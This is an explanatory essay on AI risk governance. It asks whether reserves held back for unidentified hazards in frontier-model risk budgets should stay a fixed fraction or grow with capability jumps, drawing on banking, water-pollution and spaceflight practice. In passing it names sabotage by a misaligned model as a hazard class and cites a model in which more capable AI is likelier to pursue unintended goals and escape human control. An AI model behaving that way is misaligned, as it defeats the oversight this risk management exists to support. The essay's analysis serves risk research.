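# Should reserves for unknown AI hazards grow with capability jumps?

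## Reserves for unknown hazards and jumps in capability

A risk reserve is the part of an accepted level of risk that a developer or regulator holds back for dangers nobody has identified yet. In artificial intelligence, such a reserve would apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and to catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic or large-scale sabotage by a model with the wrong goals. A developer can test a model only for hazards it has already identified. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives long context as an example of how a hazard can be missed. An assessment that covers only what a model learned about biology in training will miss the help the model can give once a user supplies a large body of technical text.

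### Dividing a total risk target

The total risk target, T, is the highest probability of catastrophe that the developer or regulator will accept from all hazards together over a stated period. The known risk, K, is the estimated probability of catastrophe from hazards that someone has identified and assessed. The reserve, R, is the part of T that belongs to no identified hazard. The rule that connects them is

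K + R ≤ T.

Suppose a regulator sets T at 1 in 10,000 per year for a developer's most capable model. It is easier to count in units of 1 in 100,000, so that T is 10 units. The developer sorts what it knows into hazard classes, meaning kinds of harm with their own causal routes. It puts help with biological weapons at 3 units, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure at 3, and sabotage by a misaligned model at 2. Known risk is then 8 units, and 2 remain for the reserve. (Adding the probabilities slightly overstates the chance that at least one catastrophe happens, because it counts a year with two of them twice. If the hazards are independent, the error here is about two in a billion.)

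A reserve can be expressed as a percentage in two ways. The reserve fraction, f, is the reserve (R) divided by the total target, here 2/10 or 20%. The margin ratio, m, is the reserve divided by the known risk (K), here 2/8 or 25%. When K and R add up to the target, f = m/(1 + m), so with a target of 10 units, "a 50% reserve" means 5 units if the percentage is f but only 3.3 if it is m.

| Reserve (units of 1 in 100,000 per year) | Room left for known risk | Reserve fraction f | Margin ratio m, target fully used |
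|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 11% |
| 2 | 8 | 20% | 25% |
| 4 | 6 | 40% | 67% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 100% |

With T fixed, each unit added to the reserve reduces the allowance for known risk by one unit. If the regulator doubles the reserve from 2 units to 4, a developer with 8 units of known risk has to remove a quarter of it by strengthening safeguards, narrowing access to the model or delaying the release. The regulator could avoid this by raising T, but then the public would bear more risk.

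A reserve also differs from unused room. Suppose known risk is 5 units, the reserve is 2, and another 3 are unused. The developer may use those 3 units, but not the reserve, to accept more risk from a known hazard, say by loosening a safeguard that annoys legitimate users.

### Unknown risk, its estimate and the reserve

The risk that unidentified hazards pose, an estimate of that risk, and the reserve set aside for it are different things that are easily confused. Nobody can observe the true risk directly. An estimate might rest on how often earlier systems surprised their makers, or on expert judgement, and it can be badly wrong. The reserve is a decision, so a regulator that estimates the unknown risk at 2 units might set aside 4 because it distrusts the estimate, or 1 because it thinks the model's benefits justify the gamble. In the second case, it should admit that it expects to miss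 its target.

The developer with 8 units of known risk and a reserve of 2 satisfies the rule exactly. But if the true unknown risk is 5 units, the model carries 13 units of risk, 30% over the target, and the developer could not tell from the calculation. Raising the reserve to 5 would not make the unidentified hazards less likely. It would bring the total back to 10 only because the developer would have to cut known risk from 8 units to 5. Some safeguards added to cut known risk, such as better monitoring, might also catch a hazard nobody had thought of, but the total of 10 does not assume they would.

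The risk from known hazards is also an estimate. NASA, which has worked with margins for spacecraft, uses the phrase "unknown and underappreciated risks" to cover both hazards missing from an assessment and hazards included but rated far too low. A reserve can cover both if whoever sets it says so.

When testers find a new hazard worth 1 unit of risk, known risk rises by 1 and the true unknown risk falls by 1, so the model is as dangerous as before. The developer then has to reduce its reserve or cut something else, and a sensible rule would specify which.

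### Capability jumps

A capability jump is a large gain in ability over the last fully assessed model, on some stated measure. Several measures are in use, and researchers dispute what each one captures. Effective compute is the training compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without better methods. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, gives an example in which three times the compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency make a ninefold increase in effective compute. A capability index combines a model's scores on many tests into a single scale. A task time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time.

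The baseline in the definition is the most recent model that went through a complete risk assessment, which may not be the previous release. Five modest updates that each multiply effective compute by 1.6 together increase it about tenfold. Anthropic's policy has a similar baseline. When the company publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes a risk analysis of the new model. The policy puts no number on "significantly", and the jump triggers a new analysis without changing how much risk the company will accept.

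Suppose the developer in the example plans two releases under a fixed reserve fraction of 20%. One is a minor update that writes somewhat better code. The other is a major release that has nine times the effective compute of anything the developer has assessed, and can carry out projects that no earlier model could attempt. Both get a reserve of 2 units. But the developer can learn a good deal about the update from its earlier tests, incident records and months of customer use, and much less about the major release. If the unknown risk is higher for the major release, a single fraction is either too small for that release or needlessly large for the update.

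This case for letting the reserve grow with the size of the jump depends on whether jumps bring new kinds of hazard, whether anyone can measure a jump before release, and how much safety evidence carries over from one model to the next. A larger reserve also leaves less room for known risk, which will probably rise too, because a much more capable model is better at the dangerous things already identified. If known risk rises from 8 units to 10 while the reserve goes from 2 to 4, the developer must cut known risk by 40%, to 6 units, to stay within the same 10-unit target. A regulator might keep the fixed fraction for its simplicity, add to the reserve or multiply it as jumps get larger, tie it to how novel a model is, or leave it unchanged and limit the size of the jump.

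### Numerical risk targets in AI practice

All of these options assume that somebody has set T, as has happened in older industries. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the US nuclear regulator requires operators to show that the risk of damage to a reactor core stays below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the risk of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. The example above uses the core-damage figure, but this doesn't show that 1 in 10,000 is right for AI, because core damage is not in itself a catastrophe for the public. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Government agencies set these limits, and companies have to show that they meet them. Behrens and Özcan found that AI developers mostly governed themselves under voluntary commitments.

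Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguished three kinds of limit for AI. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation and serves as a first filter. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving real help to a novice who wants to build a biological weapon. A risk threshold, such as T, directly limits the probability of a given harm. They thought risk thresholds were the most principled of the three but also the hardest to use, because estimates of AI risk were highly unreliable and a hard numerical limit would give developers an incentive to produce low estimates. They advised companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

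The difficulty they described remains. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the same trade-off, in which risk thresholds measure risk directly but are hard to implement reliably. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds that most public attempts to estimate AI risk stop at measuring capabilities, which are sources of risk but do not by themselves give the likelihood or severity of harm. It outlines an arrangement in which developers would model the path from capability to harm, and regulators would compare the result with a tolerance fixed in advance. It leaves the level of that tolerance to policymakers.

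Campos and colleagues come closest to the division described here. They treat risk tolerance as a budget that a developer can allocate among capabilities, so a company concentrating on coding might give a larger share to cyber misuse. One of their invented examples ties a score of 60% on a cybersecurity test to a required level of security, chosen to keep the chance of causing $500 million in damage below 1% per year. Their budget has no unassigned share. For unforeseen hazards they rely on open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model without a fixed list of dangers and the developer revises its risk models after a significant finding. This can reveal unknown hazards before release, but it makes no allowance for those the testers miss. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, also divide a total AI risk budget among data, hardware and models, leaving no part unassigned. They address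 expected harm from deployed AI systems in general, so the parallel with catastrophic risk is loose.

Developers' published frameworks are further from a numerical target than these proposals are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. None expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, though some specified one of the two. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but did not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept. Every company scored between 0 and 10% on commitments to look for new kinds of risk, the part of a framework closest in purpose to a reserve. These scores measure written commitments,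 so a company may do more in private than its framework promises, and several frameworks have changed since.

Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that developers still mostly use capability thresholds to decide what is acceptable, and often omit the safety margin that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for. More importantly for a reserve, they found that developers judge risks one at a time, and that the step of adding them up into a verdict on the whole model is "often absent or left implicit". Without that step, K has no agreed value even where the separate estimates exist. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on evidence up to early June for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It found thresholds "rarely quantitative" and urged Anthropic to replace its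 qualitative ones with numbers tied to risk.

Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, still states its thresholds in words. For each one, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, and it says the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* bases its thresholds on how much a model would contribute to particular threat scenarios, which is also a measure of capability. Judgements about actual models are expressed in words too. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. A reader cannot tell whether "very low" would fit within 8 units or 80. In the first risk report under the current generation of its policy, Anthropic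 said it focused on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". This is a reasonable use of limited attention, but it means that even a precise figure for known risk would cover only the hazards the company had chosen to assess.

No AI developer or regulator is known to have set a numerical reserve for unidentified AI hazards, though one may exist in an internal document or a little-noticed regulatory text. For now, the choice between a fixed reserve and a growing one concerns a figure that AI developers do not publish, and they do not publish the total that would include it either. Much of the evidence on how such a reserve should behave comes from spaceflight and other branches of engineering.

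## The case for a fixed fraction

Under a fixed fraction, a regulator chooses f once and every release gets the same reserve, f × T. Nobody appears to have defended this rule in print for AI, so the case for it has to come from fields where regulators already use flat percentages, mainly water pollution and bank capital. Those fields also provide evidence against it.

### A flat margin in water regulation

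The closest working example is the total maximum daily load (TMDL), the maximum amount of a pollutant that a US river or lake can receive and still meet its water quality standard. Regulators divide this load among the sources of pollution. The Clean Water Act also requires a margin of safety for any lack of knowledge about how discharges affect the water. Under guidance from the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency, regulators can provide this margin by reserving part of the load, which is the same arithmetic as K + R ≤ T.

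*Margin of Safety in TMDLs* (2020) used automated text analysis to review water pollution limits approved between 2002 and 2016. The most common margin across US states and territories was 10% of the estimated capacity, and 84% of the explicit margins were not based on any method of estimating uncertainty. Regulators have therefore run a national programme largely on a customary number, which shows that a flat fraction is workable. It is unclear whether 10% was enough, because few regulators had estimated the uncertainty it was meant to cover.

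In *Third Party TMDLs What Do They Want*, a presentation on how these limits win approval, Werbach (2010) stressed that the margin cannot be used later for growth. This matches the rule that a developer may not use its reserve. But Werbach also said there was no commonly accepted number, and the Minnesota agency advises larger margins where information is less certain. When New York applied a 10% margin to the reservoirs that supply New York City, the federal regulator accepted the figure partly because the state's model had closely matched measured phosphorus levels. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no comparable record of predictions checked against outcomes.

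### Less room for manipulation

A regulator can fix f before anyone knows which company's model will benefit. Once f and T are public, a developer can work out how much known risk its next model may carry. This fits the advice of Campos and colleagues that developers finish their risk models and predict the safeguards they will need before the final training run. If the reserve depended on the size of the model's capability jump, the developer would learn its allowance only after training.

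A reserve that grows with novelty also requires someone to judge how novel a model is, and a developer that gains from a low rating has a reason to understate the novelty. Boeing did something similar with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), new flight-control software on the 737 MAX that a failed sensor triggered in two fatal crashes. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* has a section headed "A Plan to Downplay MCAS". Fierce Electronics reported in *Boeing allowed "culture of concealment" in 737 MAX design, report says* that Boeing employees described the software as an addition to an existing system. According to a company email, certification and training could be more demanding "if we emphasize MCAS is a new function". CBS News reported that mandatory simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $400 million on its contract with Southwest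 Airlines alone.

AI developers make similar judgements about their own models. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the safety report that usually accompanies its models. A spokesperson gave TechCrunch the reason, in coverage excerpted by AllSides (2025), that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model". That may have been a fair description, but OpenAI was judging its own product. The size of a fixed reserve would not have depended on that judgement.

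The best measurements of this kind of shading come from banking. Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital, set a flat capital requirement for each broad class of assets. Its successor, Basel II, let banks use their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default, once supervisors had approved their models. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared the estimates that German banks made for the same firm in the same year. Some loans had already moved to the new rules, where a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement, and others were still under the old ones. The estimated probability of default was 22 to 29% lower for loans under the new rules. Using actual default rates instead would have raised the capital required for these loans by 76%, or €34.7 billion. The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests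 they knew the loans were risky.

This is good evidence against letting a developer's own estimates determine its reserve. But a fixed fraction protects only the reserve, because the developer still estimates known risk and can understate it.

The choice between the two percentages matters when a developer understates known risk. Suppose the true known risk is 8 units and the developer reports 6.4. If the regulator has fixed the margin ratio m at 25% of known risk, the reserve shrinks from 2 units to 1.6, so the developer benefits from both a lower reported risk and a smaller reserve. If the regulator has instead fixed f at 20% of a 10-unit target, the reserve stays at 2 units.

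The target has to be firm too. Stelling and colleagues judged one company's criteria for acceptable risk "vague and discretionary", and found that it had none for misalignment. Ziosi and colleagues note that many developers measure marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with some baseline, but choose different baselines. If the baseline is the previous generation of models, it rises with every release. A regulator could then hold the reserve at 20% of a 10-unit target for years while the absolute risk climbed. UK nuclear regulation avoids this with an absolute limit, treating a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable.

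### Simple rules and small samples

Another argument for a fixed fraction is that nobody knows enough to adjust a reserve finely. Haldane and Madouros (2012) made the general case in *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech on bank regulation. They argued that simple rules are "more robust to ignorance" because a complex rule has many settings, which end up fitting noise when there is little data.

They tested this on about 8,500 US banks, fitting several models of bank failure to random samples and using each to predict failures among the other banks. With samples of 100 banks, a model with five indicators did worse than any one of its indicators alone, and worse than a constant that gave every bank the same chance of failing. With 1,000 banks, it beat the constant but did worse than a single measure of liquidity. A regulator of frontier AI has a few dozen AI models to learn from and no catastrophes,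 so on this reasoning it should prefer something close to a constant.

The analogy is weaker than it looks. The constant in the experiment ignored differences between banks, but its level came from data, because it was the average failure rate of the sampled banks. No such average exists for AI catastrophes, so a regulator would have to choose f by judgement, and a simple rule can set the level badly wrong. Haldane and Madouros noted that the new Basel III rules set a minimum leverage ratio (a bank's equity divided by its unweighted assets) of 3%. The world's largest banks would have needed more than 7% to guard against failure in the 2008 crisis.

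Their results were also mixed. The flat leverage ratio predicted trouble better among large, complex banks, but the risk-weighted ratio predicted it better among the 8,500 mostly small ones. They also acknowledged that a flat ratio may encourage banks to take more risk per unit of assets, and suggested putting the two ratios on a more equal footing. A fixed AI reserve could create a similar incentive. If one large jump needs no bigger reserve than one small step, a developer can save money by combining several steps into a single release and assessing it once.

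### The margin ratio behind the fraction

A fixed fraction does not avoid a claim about unknown risk. For a developer that uses its whole allowance, the earlier formula f = m/(1 + m) rearranges to

m = f/(1 − f).

A regulator that sets f at 10% and intends to meet its target therefore assumes that unknown risk is at most about 0.11 times known risk. The assumed maximum ratio is 0.25 at 20%, 1 at 50%, and 4 at 80%. If a developer leaves some of its allowance unused, the reserve covers a higher ratio but the same absolute amount of unknown risk. With a 10-unit target and f at 20%, the regulator assumes that no release, however novel, carries more than 2 units of unknown risk, or 1 in 50,000 per year.

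The cost of a wrong assumption is easy to work out. Let u be the true ratio of unknown to known risk. A developer that uses its full allowance has a known risk of (1 − f)T, and so creates a total risk of (1 − f)T(1 + u). With f at 10% and u at 1, known risk is 9 units, unknown risk is another 9, and the total is 18, which is 80% over the target. (NASA has estimated ratios of this kind for spacecraft.)

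The same formula applies when releases differ. Suppose u is 0.1 for a minor update and 1 for a major release, and f is 20% for both. The update carries 8.8 units in total, which is within the target, and the major release carries 16. A regulator might still choose 20% because it can't tell the two cases apart, or because it doesn't trust anyone to try. That policy would be defensible, but it would assume a particular value of u, as would any other reserve, including none at all.

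### A reserve sized for the worst jump

A fixed fraction could still work if it were large enough to cover even the worst jump, because nobody would then have to measure jumps. If f = 80%, the reserve is 8 units and known risk may not exceed 2.

Now suppose a developer with 8 units of known risk wants to release a minor update. It must first cut that risk by three quarters, which takes two additional safeguards if each one halves the risk. A 20% reserve would have required none. If the update's true unknown risk is half a unit, the released model carries 2.5 units in total, a quarter of what the regulator was prepared to accept, and users face more refused requests, restricted access or delay because of the added safeguards.

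An update that lowered known risk from 8 units to 7 would still fail, because it would be 5 units over the limit. If the rule applied only to new releases, the developer could leave the riskier 8-unit model in service. To allow 8 units of known risk with an 80% reserve, the regulator would have to raise the target to 40 units, or 1 in 2,500 per year.

Bank regulators had a similar problem in 2012. They set capital requirements for certain derivatives portfolios at a fixed percentage of the contracts' face amount (notional value), even where gains on some contracts would largely offset losses on others. *The Dog and the Boomerang* (Noss and Murphy, 2017) reports that portfolios that had never suffered material losses then faced enormous capital requirements. Regulators worried that banks would stop putting such trades through central clearing houses, and later replaced the method with one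 that gave some credit for offsetting positions. *Improved Consideration of the Margin of Safety in Total Maximum Daily Load Development* (2004) gives several reasons why water regulators did not apply the margin rigorously, including that the margin was too large to implement in cases with little data.

An 80% reserve might not cover the worst jump anyway. No reserve can exceed the target, so if a jump brought 12 units of unknown risk, no fraction of a 10-unit target would be enough. Nuclear engineers can design for worst cases because they know which accident to analyse. Touzet and colleagues describe how they assume a sudden breach of a reactor's cooling system, together with the worst single failure of a safety system, and must show that the emergency cooling still prevents core damage. A regulator sizing a reserve for unidentified hazards has no such accident to analyse and would have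 to guess how bad the worst jump could be.

### If capability grows smoothly

A defender of the fixed fraction could instead deny that large jumps happen. If capability grows smoothly, each model is only a little better than the one before, and no release needs special treatment.

This works only if capability increases little between full assessments. Even when the trend is smooth, several modest updates can add up to a large jump before the next assessment.

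Harm would also have to grow as smoothly as ability. Suppose an attack has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed, and a model's chance of completing each one rises gradually from 70% to 90%. Its chance of completing the attack then rises from about 3% (0.7¹⁰) to 35% (0.9¹⁰). A tester who tracked single steps would see steady improvement while the attack went from nearly out of reach to a serious possibility. How often real models surprise their developers this way is an empirical question.

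Finally, the risk would have to stay roughly level over time, and smooth growth alone doesn't ensure this either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents an economic model of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In the model, the danger rises with capability because a more capable system is both more likely to pursue unintended goals and better able to escape control. The danger is expressed as a hazard rate, the chance per month of the catastrophe if it hasn't already happened. A constant rate of 0.01 adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. If the rate climbed evenly from 0.01 to 0.02 during the year, the sum would be 0.18 and the probability about 16%, without a jump in any month.

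The same thing can happen to a reserve. If unknown risk starts at 1 unit and grows by 10% with each release, it will reach 2.1 units after eight releases. A 2-unit reserve would no longer cover it, even though no single release looked unusual. A fixed fraction would remain sufficient only if developers found and corrected unknown hazards fast enough to cancel that growth.

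## Additive and multiplicative rules

A regulator that expects unknown risk to rise with capability needs a formula for increasing the reserve. The reserve depends on the number of capability jumps in the first two rules below and on known risk in the other two. R₀ is the reserve before any jump, n is the number of jumps since then, d is the amount each jump adds to the reserve, g is the factor by which each jump multiplies it, and a is a fixed minimum.

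| Rule | Reserve | Most known risk allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | R = R₀ + n·d | T − R₀ − n·d |
| Geometric | R = R₀·gⁿ | T − R₀·gⁿ |
| Ratio | R = m·K | T/(1 + m) |
| Floor plus ratio | R = a + m·K | (T − a)/(1 + m) |

The target T is again 1 in 10,000 per year, or 10 units of 1 in 100,000.

### Counting the jumps

If the regulator starts with a reserve of 1 unit, it adds 1 unit at each capability jump under the additive rule and doubles the reserve at each jump under the multiplicative rule.

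| Jumps | Additive reserve | Room for known risk | Doubling reserve | Room for known risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 16 | none |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 512 | none |

The additive reserve reaches the target after nine jumps. The doubling reserve passes it at the fourth, so even a model with no known risk would then fail. After one jump the two reserves are the same, so the experience of a single jump would not help a regulator choose between the rules. A geometric rule can also be less strict than the additive one. With g at 1.2 instead of 2, the reserve is about 5 units after nine jumps and doesn't pass the target until the thirteenth.

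The additive rule is suitable when jumps bring new hazard classes that arise independently of the old ones. Suppose half of all jumps bring a new class that adds 2 units of risk, and the rest add none. Unknown risk then rises by an average of 1 unit per jump, which matches d. After four jumps the reserve is 5 units, but there is a 5 in 16 chance that three or four of those jumps brought a new class, which would put unknown risk at 7 or 9 units. A regulator can accept this if it only wants to meet its target on average, but it needs a larger d if it wants to meet the target for each model.

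The geometric rule fits only if each jump multiplies the existing unknown risk. This could happen if new abilities become dangerous in combination with old ones. Five distinct abilities can form 32 sets (counting the empty set), six can form 64, and each further ability doubles the number again. But most combinations are harmless. If hazards come only from pairs of abilities, adding a sixth ability raises the number of pairs from 10 to 15, and each later ability raises it by a smaller proportion. Doubling therefore looks too steep for most hazards of this kind, although nobody has the data to determine the right factor.

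Both rules treat every jump as the same size. This assumes that someone can measure jumps and that developers don't split one into several releases too small to count. Neither rule lets the reserve fall, although people find faults in a system as they use it and developers correct them. Suppose these corrections remove half of the unknown risk between jumps, and each jump then adds 1 unit. Unknown risk that starts at 1 unit rises to 1.5, then 1.75, and levels off at 2. If they remove only a quarter, because the jumps come faster, it levels off at 4. In the doubling case, removing half between jumps would cancel the growth. The additive reserve fills the target after nine jumps only because the rule doesn't subtract the risk removed by fixing faults along the way.

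### Reserves in proportion to known risk

Under the ratio rule, the reserve R is m times the known risk K. Substituting R = m·K into K + R ≤ T gives K(1 + m) ≤ T, so known risk may not exceed T/(1 + m). With a target T of 10 units, the limit is 5 units when m is 1, 2 units when m is 4, and 1 unit when m is 9. A developer with 8 units of known risk would have to cut it by 37.5%, 75% or 87.5%, respectively. Ratios from 1 to 9 are within the range that NASA-funded researchers suggest for new space systems, and a regulator might choose among them based on how novel the system is.

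The formula does not contain n, so after a jump the reserve grows only if known risk has also grown or the regulator raises m. If m is constant, a ratio rule leads to the same release decisions as a fixed fraction. A ratio rule therefore becomes stricter with capability only if m rises with capability. The size of the reserve matters separately only if somebody uses K + R to estimate the model's total risk, for instance to publish the estimate or to weigh it against the model's benefits.

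There is still a reason to think in ratios. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett argue in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that unknown risk tends to scale with known risk, because engineers who correct a known fault usually protect against others as well. For example, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in 2003 after foam from its fuel tank punctured a wing. NASA then began photographing the surfaces of other shuttles in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs could also reveal damage from micrometeoroids and orbital debris, one of the main dangers to any spacecraft. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, engineers made control-room instruments more informative, which helps operators in many kinds of emergency.

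Known and unknown risk can also rise together because they have a common cause, such as haste. Benjamin and colleagues cite a method of analysing human error in which a continual lack of time makes mistakes up to five times as likely. Rushed engineers make more of the mistakes that a risk model includes, and presumably more of those it leaves out. Complexity may also raise both kinds of risk, because a failed part can disrupt another in a way the designers never considered. If haste raises each kind of risk from 1 unit to 5, a ratio rule with m = 1 also raises the reserve to 5. An additive reserve would not change, because there was no capability jump.

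The paper draws a parallel with cost overruns that shows the appeal of ratios over absolute amounts. In inflation-adjusted dollars, the Apollo programme cost about $107 billion more than first estimated, and the Hubble Space Telescope about $7.5 billion more. But the final costs were similar multiples of the first estimates, 3.0 for Apollo and 3.3 for Hubble. These famous overruns may not be typical, and a project's cost is much easier to observe than its risk.

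Benjamin and colleagues also say that the argument fails if engineers correct only the specific events in a known accident scenario, because unknown risk then stays the same. Suppose a model carries 8 units of known risk and 8 of unknown risk, and m is 1, so the developer must bring known risk down to 5. Limiting access to vetted users might cut both risks in the same proportion, which would reduce the true total from 16 units to 10. Training a filter to block questions about particular pathogens might bring known risk down to 5 but leave unknown risk at 8, for a total of 13. The regulator would see the same calculation in both cases, with a reserve of 5 units.

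The launch records in the same paper fit a constant ratio less well than the argument suggests. Benjamin and colleagues fitted risk curves for four launch systems. In the early flights, when unknown and underappreciated faults dominated, total risk fell by about 1.8% per flight on all four. Known risk fell by about 0.6% per flight on the shuttle but only 0.09% on the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets. If the ratio of unknown to known risk had been constant, unknown risk would have fallen much faster on the shuttle than on the Soviet rockets. They think it fell at similar rates because every programme corrected unexpected faults as soon as they appeared. A ratio may therefore be a reasonable guide before a system's first flight, which is what they use it for, but a poor one once the system is in service.

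The suggested ratios also rise with time pressure. If that is right, haste raises unknown risk more than known risk, and a regulator that kept m constant would set aside too little for the most hurried projects.

### When developers examine few hazards

The most serious problem with a ratio rule is that a developer can have a low known risk because it has examined very little. Suppose two developers have identical models. Developer A assesses help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and sabotage, and finds 3, 3 and 2 units of risk. Developer B assesses only sabotage and finds 2. With m at 1, A needs a reserve of 8 units, so its total is 16 and it fails. B needs a reserve of only 2, so its total is 4 and it passes with 6 units to spare. B gets the smaller reserve even though its model has every hazard that A found, plus any that A missed.

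This problem is familiar in toxicology. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely and can lead to health-protective actions* (2022) recalls that a committee of the US National Academies objected to risk assessments that implicitly treated a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of no harm. Benjamin and colleagues similarly limit their ratios to cases where the estimate of known risk is consistent with results from comparable systems that have long operating records and full assessments. The ratios do not apply to an assessment that knowingly leaves out potentially important sources of risk. No frontier AI model has a comparable predecessor of that kind, and Anthropic's first risk report under its current policy is a limited assessment in this sense because it concentrated on a few salient risks.

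Risk estimates for the space shuttle show how large the error can be. In 1982 a consulting firm used engineering judgement to estimate the chance of losing a crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. A later reconstruction, made with knowledge of both shuttle accidents, put the risk on the first flight at about 1 in 12. Even the largest ratio discussed above, m = 9, would have raised the firm's higher figure only to 1 in 100.

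Later shuttle estimates also varied with how much they covered. A 1995 analysis that included only some phases of flight and some vehicle systems gave 1 in 131, and a 1998 analysis that did not integrate the parts of the vehicle gave 1 in 234. Full assessments between 2003 and 2010 gave between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90. Coverage is not the only reason for the difference, because the shuttle itself changed over those years. But with any constant m, the 1998 figure would have produced a reserve less than half as large as the lowest full assessment would have.

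A ratio rule also discourages developers from looking for hazards. With m at 4, the allowance for known risk is 2 units, and a newly found hazard worth 1 unit uses half of it. An equivalent fixed fraction has the same effect. A defender could reply that one overlooked hazard suggests there are others, so the reserve should grow after a discovery. This is plausible if the developer built the model in a hurry, but less so if it found the hazard because it had doubled its testing.

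Adding a floor keeps the reserve from shrinking to nothing, but a low floor still lets B pass. Suppose the regulator sets a at 2 units and keeps m at 1. A developer that examined no hazards would still have to set aside 2 units, and known risk could be as high as (10 − 2)/2 = 4 units. B, which reports 2, needs a reserve of 4 and passes with a total of 6. A, which reports 8, needs a reserve of 10 and fails by a wider margin than before. To stop B, the regulator would have to set the floor above 6 units, and then no developer could carry as much as 2 units of known risk, however thoroughly it had tested.

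No other choice of a and m would help, because any rule that calculates the reserve from K alone, and doesn't lower it as K rises, is equivalent to a single cap on known risk. A developer can get under that cap by examining less. To treat A and B differently, a regulator needs a rule that depends on which hazards they examined. Banks and toxicologists both have such rules.

### Add-ons and multipliers in bank capital

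Banks hold capital against losses on the securities and derivatives they trade. With a supervisor's permission, a bank can use its own models to calculate its expected shortfall, roughly the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes, under conditions like those of a past crisis. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* sets the international standard for turning that figure into a capital requirement, and the EU regulation that Better Regulation (2019) reproduces gives the calculation in words. Leaving aside a separate charge for the risk of default, the bank must hold the higher of two amounts:

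- the latest expected shortfall plus the latest stress-scenario charge;
- the 60-day average of expected shortfall times a multiplier, plus the 60-day average of the stress-scenario charge.

The multiplier is at least 1.5, which corresponds to m = 0.5. If a bank's average expected shortfall is €100 million and its stress-scenario charge is €30 million, it must hold €150 million + €30 million = €180 million. The first amount matters when risk rises suddenly. If expected shortfall doubled to €200 million overnight, the average would rise only to about €102 million, but the bank would have to hold €200 million + €30 million = €230 million straight away. An AI developer that averaged its risk over several models could also hide a jump, and a regulator could prevent this by using the new model's own figure whenever it was higher.

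The stress-scenario charge bears most directly on developer B. It covers prices and rates for which a bank has too little data to use its model. The bank must propose a severe scenario for each of these, and must assume the maximum possible loss if the supervisor finds none acceptable. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks, and its *Internal model approach* (2023) describes a further charge for "risks not in model". A framework for risks missing from an older type of model already existed, and the PRA's *CP16/22* had proposed revising it.

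An AI regulator could copy the approach by listing hazard classes and adding a default amount of risk for each one a developer had not examined. Suppose the default is 4 units per class, and the reserve for hazards not on the list is 2 units. A examined all three classes and found 8 units of risk, so its total is 10 and it just passes. B found 2 units in the class it examined. Adding 8 for the two classes it skipped and 2 for unlisted hazards brings its total to 12, so it fails. If B then examines the other two classes and finds 3 units in each, its total falls to 10 and it passes too. The rule gives developers a reason to test as long as the default is higher than what testing usually finds.

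The weakness is that the regulator can only charge for hazard classes on its list. A bank knows which prices it cannot model, but a regulator cannot charge a developer for skipping a test of a hazard that nobody has thought of. The last 2 units in the example still have to cover those hazards, and the regulator still has to decide whether that amount should grow with capability.

Bank supervisors also adjust the multiplier to a model's record. They compare each day's actual losses with the losses the model predicted, and a poor record can raise m by as much as 0.5, from 0.5 to 1. AI catastrophes are too rare for this comparison. The Basel Committee accepts that the method fails even for the default risk of traded positions, which banks must measure at a severity expected once in 1,000 years. The AI target in the example is ten times rarer. For default risk, the Committee tells banks to rely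 on indirect checks such as stress tests, and not to limit those checks to events that have already happened.

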